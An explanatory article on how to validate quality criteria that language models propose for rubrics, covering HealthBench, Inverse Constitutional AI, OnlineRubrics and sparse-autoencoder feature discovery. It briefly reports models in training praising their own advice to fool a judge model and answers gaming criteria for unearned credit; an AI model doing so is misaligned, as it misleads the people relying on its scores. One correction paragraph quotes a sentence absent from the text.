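# How to verify quality criteria that a model proposes and experts never listed

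## What is a model-proposed quality dimension, and how can it be wrong?

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, usually with a weight on each. A criterion is a single statement that the work either meets or doesn't. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models now use them to mark responses to questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice.

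*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several aspects separately, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is atomic. A group of 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points.

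Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a case where a clinician asks about a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. Their company's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never directed the clinician to emergency help, so it scored minus 3 out of a possible 25, which the scoring rule raises to zero.

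Marking thousands of answers this way by hand would take too long, so it is done by a judge model, a language model that reads an answer and a criterion and returns a verdict. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, and judge models were compared with experts on 101 of those tasks. Two of the three judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This comparison tested how well judge models apply a criterion, not whether the criterion belongs on the list.

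The same score can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kind that earned more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $s$ the score on that criterion. One set of criteria can serve both purposes. For *RAR^2* (2026), researchers at Tencent and three universities split the HealthBench conversations, with their physician-written rubrics, into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A bad criterion in a test misranks some answers, whereas a bad criterion in training teaches a model to write them.

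Experts are expensive, and language models can also write criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a model received the same case materials as clinicians and wrote rubrics in the same format for evaluating clinical notes. The clinicians' rubrics had to pass a validation check before use, but the model's did not. Sometimes a model writes a criterion that matches nothing on the experts' list. That criterion may describe an unlisted quality dimension, which is a way work can be better or worse that the experts never wrote down.

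Suppose physicians have written a rubric for answers to patients' questions, and a model proposes adding the criterion "says which fact about the patient would change the advice". A patient asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore back. One answer gives a dose and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain persists. Another adds that patients who have kidney disease or take a blood thinner should avoid ibuprofen. Only the second answer meets the new criterion.

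This criterion sounds sensible, but so do many others. There is some reason to think this one matters. According to *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), automated tests may overestimate how well models help people, because the tests assume that users know which context to share. A patient who doesn't know that their kidneys are relevant won't mention them.

### Trins and proxes

This difficulty is older than language models. Ellis Page began work on grading essays by computer in the mid-1960s, and in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* he distinguished what teachers care about from what a machine could count. A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to the human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is a variable that the computer measures as an approximation or correlate of a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

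Page took 272 essays by high-school students, had at least four teachers judge each one independently, and programmed a computer to measure 30 proxes. Average word length had a correlation of 0.51 with the teachers' grades, the number of commas 0.34, and essay length 0.32. Together, the 30 proxes reached a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the grades. When Page fitted weights for the proxes on half of the essays and used them to grade the other half, the program's marks agreed with individual teachers' marks about as well as the teachers' marks agreed with one another.

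The gap between a measure and the quality it stands for is easy to see when an essay is scored by counting commas, but harder to see when the criterion is written in plain English. "Says which fact about the patient would change the advice" reads like a trin (an intrinsic quality), since it describes something a physician might care about. But the score uses a judge model's verdict on that criterion, and the verdict is a prox (a measurable stand-in). The score can therefore be wrong because the verdict doesn't match the criterion or because the criterion doesn't match good advice.

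### What the proposal may turn out to be

In the best case, the criterion captures a real dimension of quality that the physicians' rubric lacks. Among answers that score the same on the rubric, those that meet the criterion lead to less harm for patients. This comparison tests the criterion's incremental validity, which is how much it improves the prediction of quality beyond the criteria already in use.

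*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) tests six criteria that a language model proposed for rating surgeons' remarks to trainees during operations. Earlier researchers had mostly classified what surgeons say, while the model's criteria, including urgency, clarity and encouragement, are largely about how they say it. The team scored 4,210 remarks on the six criteria and tried to predict whether the trainee then changed what they were doing. The human-made categories alone reached an AUROC of 0.70 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and adding the six scores raised it to 0.78. The new criteria carry information that the old categories missed, but it is less clear that all of it is about quality, as the encouragement score will show.

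A proposed dimension can also be an existing one in new words. HealthBench already has themes for seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty, and one of its criteria, shown by Ravichandran and colleagues, gives 5 points for suitable hedging or conditional responses. The ibuprofen answer with its kidney warning might already earn those points, in which case the new criterion would reward the same merit twice. The two criteria may still differ, because an answer can ask five questions without saying which reply would matter, or hedge with "this depends on your health" without naming any fact.

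*(Correction: the last sentence above, beginning "I would be too quick", came out garbled. It should read: "The two are not quite the same, however: an answer can ask five questions without saying which reply would matter, or hedge with 'this depends on your health' and name no fact at all.")*

Comparing the wording of criteria does not show whether a new one is useful. *RubricRAG* (2026) measures redundancy as the share of generated criteria pairs that are overly similar. It also counts all generated criteria without a close enough match in the reference rubric as "hallucinations", whether or not they are useful.

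A criterion can also look good by chance. If the model found its criterion in 40 pairs of answers, the preferred answer might name a deciding fact in 27 of them. A fair coin flipped 40 times gives at least 27 heads about once in fifty tries, so if the model tried 100 worthless criteria, about two would look this good. Page used 30 proxes and lowered the correlation for essay organization from 0.62 to 0.55 to remove what the paper calls "capitalization on chance". Judge models also add noise. In the *RAR^2* experiments, criteria with unstable verdicts on the same answer made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench.

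A pattern can also recur in new data and still mislead because of a confounder, a third factor that links the criterion to quality even though the criterion itself has no effect on it. Length is a likely confounder, since answers that name a deciding fact tend to be longer, and longer answers may also contain more of the other things patients need. The encouragement score in the surgical study may also be confounded. Trainees changed their behavior less often after encouraging remarks (rate ratio 0.88). Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that such remarks often affirm what a trainee is already doing right, which leaves nothing to change. If so, the trainee's performance explains both the encouragement and the lack of change.

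A rater habit raises the ratings of some answers without those answers being any better. Physicians might like the conditional sentence because it sounds like a careful colleague, whether or not it helps patients. Education Week (1995), in an article on Page's later software, noted that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Page's original design could not reveal whether those essays deserved the higher scores, because it used the teachers' judgments as the trins, so any habit the teachers shared counted as quality.

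Finally, the criterion may be a real sign of quality that is easy to fake. A model could end every answer with "this may change if you are pregnant, have kidney disease or take other medicines", even an answer about removing a splinter. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines a related failure, which it calls "vacuous credit", by testing whether a criterion still earns credit after the required evidence is removed. A criterion can be both real and gameable, so this verdict and the first one can both apply.

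### Why the experts left it out

Checks on expert rubrics mostly assess the criteria already listed. For PRBench, independent experts marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree" and reached 93.9% agreement, but this figure doesn't measure whether any criteria are missing. A second expert also reviewed and edited each rubric, but could add only criteria they thought of.

Some knowledge never comes to mind because it is tacit. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. They left out 71% of the clinical knowledge steps and 73% of the decision steps on a list drawn up with other surgeons. Structured interviews raised the share of all steps that experts described from 44% to 66%, so they still left out about a third even when prompted. The sample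 is tiny, but the mechanism fits the running example, in which a physician may ask about kidneys out of habit and never think of it as a rule for good answers.

Experts also forget criteria. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, gave business students a week to list what mattered to them in choosing a summer internship, then showed them a master list. The 28 who finished marked about 15 objectives as important, including about 8 they had not listed. On a nine-point scale, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and their own 7.4. They rated a bogus objective 2.9, which suggests that they were not approving everything they saw. These were students describing their own goals, so the proportion may not carry over to physicians writing rubrics. In a follow-up, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people do not think broadly enough about the range of objectives, or deeply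 enough within the range they do consider.

A third group of omissions is deliberate. In an emergency, listing facts that might change the advice takes time, and one HealthBench example from Ravichandran and colleagues awards points to an answer that does not seek unnecessary context. Physicians could have considered the proposed criterion and rejected it for that reason. They could also have rejected it because of how it was worded. Akyürek and colleagues required criteria that are true or false and on which most readers would agree, and physicians might well disagree about which facts "would change the advice". In that case, the dimension behind the criterion may still be sound.

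The remaining possibility is that the experts did not know the dimension mattered. For example, patients may speak up more often when an answer names one deciding fact than when it lists ten. A physician would notice this only by comparing hundreds of answers with what patients did next.

Experts react differently to the proposed criterion depending on why they didn't list it. Those who forgot it, or knew it only tacitly, will often recognize it. Those who had already rejected it will say no, and those who never knew it may also say no, even if it is right. Asking why they said no helps separate these two groups, because experts who had already rejected the criterion can usually explain what was wrong with it.

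## How do models find criteria that nobody wrote down?

A language model could have arrived at the criterion "says which fact about the patient would change the advice" in several ways. A developer may have described the task and asked the model for criteria. Or the developer may have shown it pairs of answers, marked the better one in each, and asked what set the better answers apart. Or another kind of network may have found a recurring difference between answers, and the language model only put that difference into words. The evidence for the criterion and the mistakes to look for differ in each case, even if the wording is the same.

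### Asking from the task alone

In the simplest procedure, a model reads the prompt and any background the developer supplies, then writes a rubric. The model in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* wrote rubrics this way from the case materials. The procedure needs no answers or ratings, so it takes little effort and works even for a question nobody has answered yet.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had OpenAI's o3-mini write rubrics from scratch for prompts that already had human-written ones, then trained copies of one small model on each set. Training on the human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On general prompts, the model scored 61.0 with the human-written rubrics and 58.8 with o3-mini's. It also scored 58.8 when trained on a judge model's overall rating of each answer,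 without a rubric.

That score counts only human-written criteria, so a good criterion that no human listed could not have raised it directly. But the machine-written rubrics also did worse on three of the five measures from public benchmarks, which don't use the human rubrics.

The bigger limitation is probably the kind of criteria that models produce. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) gave a model pairs of options without telling it which one people preferred. The model listed reasons to choose either option and condensed them into a few named dimensions. For chatbot answers, the 15 dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, which anyone who has marked essays could have listed. Together, the 15 dimensions covered only about 6% of the measured variation between answers, and they overlapped more than the dimensions the method produced for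 movies, wines and moral dilemmas.

The most likely error here is therefore that the model restates a familiar dimension in new words. A model might well propose that an answer should name the deciding fact, because its training text contains plenty of advice on talking to patients. In that case, physicians would probably recognize the idea. It is harder to see how a model could learn from the task alone that patients speak up more when an answer names one fact than when it lists ten. It could guess this, but the procedure can't show whether the guess is right.

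### Showing the model which answer won

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started from people's choices instead. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a model judges answers by it. The inverse problem starts with the judgments and looks for the list:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n.$$

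Here $p_o$ denotes the original choices between pairs of answers, $p_M(c)$ denotes the choices a language model $M$ makes when following the constitution $c$, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles allowed.

The algorithm has five steps. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the algorithm groups similar principles and then keeps one at random from each group. In the fourth step, the model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one answer, the other, or "not relevant". The last step discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top $n$.

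Findeis and colleagues first tried this on choices that followed rules they had planted, such as preferring cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The constitutions often came close to the planted rules. For a harder test, they took human choices between chatbot answers and flipped them, so the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped choices 27% of the time without a constitution. With a constitution drawn from 65 flipped pairs, it agreed 66% of the time on new pairs.

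The method can recover even a bad rule from the choices. On the unflipped data, some constitutions included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. The raters probably never meant to reward padding, but their choices favored it. The typical error of this approach is therefore to include raters' habits among the criteria.

A model asked why a rater chose answer A will give a reason even if the rater clicked at random, so its proposals are weak evidence by themselves. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried. Even a principle that passes these steps may be the wrong one. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that raters used the principles, and that several different constitutions, or sets of principles, may explain the same choices equally well.

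Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, also found that models apply the same principle inconsistently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they picked the same answer 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. For example, one judge model might count "check with your doctor if you take other medicines" as naming a deciding fact, while another might want the medicine named.

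How the principles are combined also matters. A judge model that read the whole list disagreed with a simple majority vote over the same principles on about 27% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues then tried a refinement called ICAI+, which drops weak principles early and has a model rewrite middling ones after seeing cases where they succeeded and failed. The disagreement fell to about 22%, which suggests that the principles became clearer. But the share of human choices that a judge model could reconstruct rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, which is within the margin of error.

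### Repeating the comparison during training

Inverse Constitutional AI runs once, on a finished set of choices. During training, a model's answers keep changing and new faults appear. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that learned to praise their own advice as "the most relevant", which often fooled the judge model. A rubric written before training is unlikely to contain a criterion against such self-praise.

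The OnlineRubrics method repeats the comparison at every training step. For each prompt, the model in training writes eight answers, and a control model (the original model or the version from the previous step) writes eight more. For each of the eight resulting pairs, o3-mini reads both answers and the existing rubric, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. A second pass merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. These join the rubric for that prompt, which the judge model then uses to score the answers.

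Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, this procedure does not give o3-mini human choices to explain or tell it which answer is better. The model's instructions are to base every criterion on something in the answers, add nothing from its own knowledge, and separate helpful answers from those that game the system.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues say this rubric overlooks a desirable addition in one answer, "This reaction is specific to CO2". But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this addition would reward a false statement.

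The authors also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, some of which are missing from the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the training update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ the update that the rubric produces. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1,$$

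where the square root measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters $\theta$, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion shrinks that last term. The argument assumes that the new criterion belongs on the true list, however. A false criterion can add as much to the bound as a missing one of the same weight.

The added criteria raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a public test of chatbot answers, to 55.0%, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone. When o3-mini saw one answer at a time instead of two, the win rate was 48.1%, so comparing two answers seems to matter. Scores on new prompts, graded with only human-written rubrics, also rose, from 61.0 to 63.2.

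These gains come from the whole batch of criteria, so they don't show which ones helped. Many of the added criteria rewarded evidence, practicality or clear organization. Another penalized any process "that can't be reproduced without modern technology", which presumably suited one unusual prompt.

### Learning features first and naming them afterwards

All of these procedures depend on a language model detecting the difference, but a weak pattern across thousands of pairs may not stand out in any one of them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (preprint, October 2025) therefore looked for recurring differences before putting them into words. The conference version (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adds further checks.

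The method begins with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, 1,536 in this case, that a network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting the embedding of answer B from that of answer A gives

$$e_\Delta=e_A-e_B.$$

This list reflects how the two answers differ, but nobody can interpret it directly. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, converts it into a more readable form. Its encoder turns $e_\Delta$ into a list $z$ of 32 numbers, called features, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of $e_\Delta$ from them. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while allowing only about 4 of the 32 features to be active (nonzero) for an average pair.

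Allowing only a few features per pair makes them easier to interpret. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a large collection of texts may span many concepts, while a single text usually contains only a few. Under this limit, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference between answers. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that answer B does. This stage does not use the raters' choices.

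Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different samples, which gives five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then takes each description and marks 300 fresh pairs: +1 if the description fits answer A better, −1 if it fits answer B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The fidelity of a description $d_j$ is the correlation between these marks and the feature's own values:

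$$\text{fidelity}(d_j)=\operatorname{corr}_i\big(z_{ij},\,m_i(d_j)\big),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on pair $i$ and $m_i(d_j)$ is the mark. The team keeps the best of the five descriptions. It drops the feature if even that correlation is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many features at once.

Only then do the raters' choices come in. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to them:

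$$\Pr(\text{A wins})=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big).$$

The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, with weight $\gamma$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when length, a likely confounder, is held constant. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature raises a 50% chance of winning to about 60%.

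Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets of paired answers. The table shows some of the features and the change in win rate for each, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
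| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Several of these findings bear on the ibuprofen example. Raters in HH-RLHF favored direct advice over clarifying questions and marked down uncertainty, and whether an answer depended on circumstances hardly affected raters' choices in Community Alignment. If naming a deciding fact does help patients, ordinary raters may not favor answers that do it, and could even prefer answers that don't. Raters' choices can be unreliable in other ways too. The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, often in favor of toxic content.

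### How well the features held up

The team used the features to predict which answer raters would choose, to test how much the features explain. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing, and a reward model reached 0.766. A reward model is a network trained directly on the choices, whose predictions come without reasons. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), so the 32 features miss much of what influenced the HH-RLHF raters.

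Some Community Alignment raters had also written why they preferred an answer. The sparse autoencoder had no access to these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the features active on the same pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. Random inactive features matched 33.3% of the time, so part of the 60.4% reflects broad descriptions or lenient matching. The difference is still large enough to show that the features often correspond to reasons that raters would give, but it doesn't show that those reasons are good.

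Finally, three outside machine-learning researchers rated the ten strongest features from each of five datasets, leaving out any that did not significantly predict choices. They found all 47 remaining features interpretable and said that 41 helped them understand what people prefer. They did not rate the features as domain experts, and nobody asked whether answers with these features were better.

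The method can also miss things that matter for medical advice. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. They also embedded the answers without the prompts, because adding the prompts made little difference on average. But an answer should mention kidney disease if the question is about ibuprofen and not if it is about a splinter, and the question isn't always clear from the answer alone.

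### From a feature to a criterion

Each feature is a column of numbers, and a language model names it by interpreting five examples. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features got a name that passed the fidelity test. The others may include real dimensions of quality, but a rubric can't include them because nobody can state what they measure.

The test is also not very demanding. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The mean fidelity was 0.33, so a typical name is only a rough guide to when its feature is active.

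The mismatch matters because the regression uses the feature, while a rubric uses its name. Suppose a feature responds both to answers that name a deciding fact and to answers with many "if" sentences, but GPT-5, given five examples, describes it only as "names a fact that would change the advice". The coefficient $\beta_j$ describes the mixture, but a judge model that applies the name rewards only naming the fact, which raters may have ignored. Checking this requires repeating the regression with the judge model's verdicts in place of the feature's values. Movva and colleagues did something similar to compare preferences across datasets, using a language model to mark 10,000 pairs per dataset according to the written descriptions.

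An accurate name for a criterion can also mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability lost far more often. Hostility to the environment probably doesn't explain this, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political center or on the left. The team read the pairs and found that sustainability had nothing to do with most of the questions. The raters seem to have disliked the irrelevance, so a criterion that penalized sustainability would do harm wherever sustainability was relevant.

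This route is therefore prone to misnaming features and to confounding. The autoencoder picks up whatever differs consistently between answers, and controlling for length leaves any other confounders in place. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause the preferences.

The autoencoder finds features that the direct approach misses. Movva and colleagues compared it with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. Of the autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in one regression, 34 of the autoencoder's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant, so each method found something the other had missed. The autoencoder's features tended to be more specific than Inverse Constitutional AI's principles.

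### Newer ways of finding and naming features

The features that best predict choices may be hard for people to name. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared five ways of extracting 32 features from about 27,700 pairs of answers, using choices made by three judge models. A sparse autoencoder gave 18 features with a name that passed a fidelity test, and principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, gave 4. Features from both methods predicted the choices modestly, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67. Features from a network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of them got a name that passed.

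Wedgwood and colleagues also found that all three judge models tended to prefer answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while human raters tended to prefer flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. A rubric based on criteria extracted from a judge model's choices would favor the same kinds of answers as the model.

Another method finds features without comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare each text with five others and propose features in plain words. Their algorithm then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a language model's ability to predict the texts. A separate model learns which features people prefer only after this selection. On a set of Reddit answers, 14 features found this way predicted preferences about as well as 14 that experts had designed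 (65.8% against 65.9%), and 50 features did slightly better, at 67.9%. On HH-RLHF, the experts' features still predicted preferences better.

Rater habits can still influence which features this method proposes, because Bravansky and colleagues extracted the features from 1,000 answers per dataset that raters had preferred. The habits also influence what a model learns from the raters' preferences. Another weakness is that a feature, such as a text's topic, can help to predict the text without having anything to do with its quality.

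A sparse autoencoder can also work with far more than 32 features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one with about 65,000 features, trained on a language model's internal states. They hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features revealed the correlations. A language model that read all the texts found the correlations only when the texts were in certain orders.

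Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different chatbots. One of their top findings was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models. They relabeled the 200 features that differed most, rather than relying on the feature names, and then had a judge model check every proposed difference against every answer. Even so, the approach cost between an eighth and a half as much as using language models alone.

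Peng and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody has specified, but that simpler methods, including just prompting a language model, are better at detecting known concepts. For rubrics, this suggests using the autoencoder to find a candidate criterion and a judge model to apply it, with a new check that the written criterion still predicts what the feature predicted.

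Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem of interpreting an unnamed feature by naming each dimension before looking for it in the embeddings. A model produces the named dimensions from its list of reasons. A judge model then compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best fits those verdicts. The drawback is lower coverage, as the 6% figure for chatbot answers shows.

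Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. The named dimensions predicted people's choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Some participants could also remove statements about their tastes that they thought were wrong. In the movie study, these corrections did not improve predictions (the change was −0.7 points), but participants still preferred the corrected summary and rated its predictions as more accurate.

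## What should a new criterion be checked against?

To test a criterion such as "says which fact about the patient would change the advice", developers need a measure of quality to compare it with, called a reference standard. Skalnes and colleagues report that most papers on machine-written rubrics use the experts' own list. But if the list defines quality, a criterion that matches nothing on it fails by definition, however much it helps patients.

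### Scoring against the experts' list

*RubricRAG* shows this circularity in a formula. For $n$ generated criteria $\hat c_j$ and the physicians' criteria $c_i$, it defines the "hallucination" rate as

$$H_\tau=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_i\, s(\hat c_j,c_i)<\tau\Big],$$

where $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is the threshold that a criterion's closest match must reach. When a model wrote criteria from the conversation alone, 55.7% of them were hallucinations at a threshold of 0.2, but only 8.7% at 0.1. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar conversations lowered these rates to 41.6% and 3.1%.

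In one conversation, a woman is in labor at a rural health post that has no surgery unit. One generated criterion rewards acknowledging uncertainty, for example by telling her to seek a transfer if she is unsure. Another rewards advising her to have a birth plan in place, which is odd advice for someone already in labor. Neither has a close counterpart among the physicians' 14 criteria. Any new criterion below the threshold gets the same score, whether it is useful or pointless.

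Similarity to experts' criteria can also shape what models propose. *RubricRAG* trained one version of its generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward that gave more weight to similarity to the physicians' criteria than to everything else combined. A generator trained this way learns to avoid dimensions that the experts didn't list.

Developers have good reason to worry about invented criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) asked people to choose the better of two answers by following a rubric. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini-written ones. The paper also reports the share of generated criteria with no human match. Many of these criteria may well be bad, but the lack of a match doesn't show which ones.

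Matching generated criteria to expert criteria is also unreliable because the result depends on how strictly a match is defined. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026), the overlap between generated and expert rubrics fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. Covering the right topics doesn't guarantee the right scores either. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a comparison of rubric generators for financial research, the rival method Qworld covered more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric did, but its scores agreed least with the experts' scores on all three benchmarks. The rival methods often named what to check without giving the value that a correct answer should contain.

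Skalnes and colleagues therefore compare criteria by their effect on answers rather than by their wording. For answers to 105 HealthBench conversations, they had the model that wrote each answer edit it as lightly as possible to satisfy one generated criterion that the answer had failed. Then they checked whether the edited answer met any more of the physicians' criteria. For 82% to 87% of the generated criteria, it did not, and they label these criteria "irrelevant" to the expert rubric.

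A real unlisted dimension would also produce this result. Suppose an editor adds the kidney warning to the ibuprofen answer. If the answer then also earns the physicians' points for suitable hedging, the new criterion at least partly repeats an old one. If no verdict on the old criteria changes, the new criterion is probably distinct, but it could still be worthless. The edits can also change more than developers intend, since they made answers about 15% longer on average.

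*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends treating the expert's answer sheet as a reference, not as the only right answer. Graders would classify each deviation from the sheet before deciding whether it is an error. To classify a criterion that a model proposes, they would need evidence from outside the experts' list.

### Votes, expert judgments and outcomes

The table compares the experts' list with three other reference standards.

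| Reference standard | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | whether the criterion repeats something the experts wrote down | whether an unlisted criterion is any good |
| Rater preferences | whether people choose answers that meet the criterion | whether those answers deserve to win |
| Blind overall expert judgment | whether experts reward a dimension that they never listed | whether the experts share a bad habit or overlook something important |
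| Later outcomes | whether people fare better after receiving answers that meet the criterion | whether the criterion caused the difference, and which outcomes should count |

Rater preferences are the easiest of these to collect in bulk. On LMArena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often supplied unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

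Suppose a developer turned this finding into the criterion "fulfills the request instead of refusing". The criterion would predict votes on new pairs, even after controlling for length, and collecting more votes of the same kind would only make it look more certain. But a vote records what one visitor wanted, and a dangerous answer may harm someone else.

The LMArena voters' preference against refusals conflicts with other standards. In the HH-RLHF dataset, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After the team reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with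 no clear loss on other skills. Some refusals deserve to lose, so a criterion that rewarded every refusal would also be wrong.

For medical advice, developers could instead ask physicians to rate whole answers. The physicians should not see the proposed criterion, because someone who has just read "says which fact would change the advice" will look for that fact. These ratings suit tacit knowledge, since a physician may notice that an answer is missing something they never thought to put in a rubric.

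However, physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion did not all agree. Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was tied to the particular case or to chance. Physicians disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about seeking context, which are close to the ibuprofen example. Overall ratings could vary even more, because each physician must also decide how much each part of an answer matters.

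Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving the physicians fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement, but it could also make this criterion seem less useful than it is, because the criterion matters most when the patient has left something out. For example, a kidney warning adds little if the case already says that the patient has healthy kidneys.

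Experts' lists can also conflict with experts' own work. In *RubricRAG*, answers written by physicians earned only about 37% of the available points on physicians' rubrics. Skalnes and colleagues found that the physicians' answers scored higher than deliberately poor ones on these rubrics only about 60% of the time. Some of the poor answers were not very poor, and busy physicians may write short answers. Even so, a criterion that fails a check against experts' lists could pass a check against their answers.

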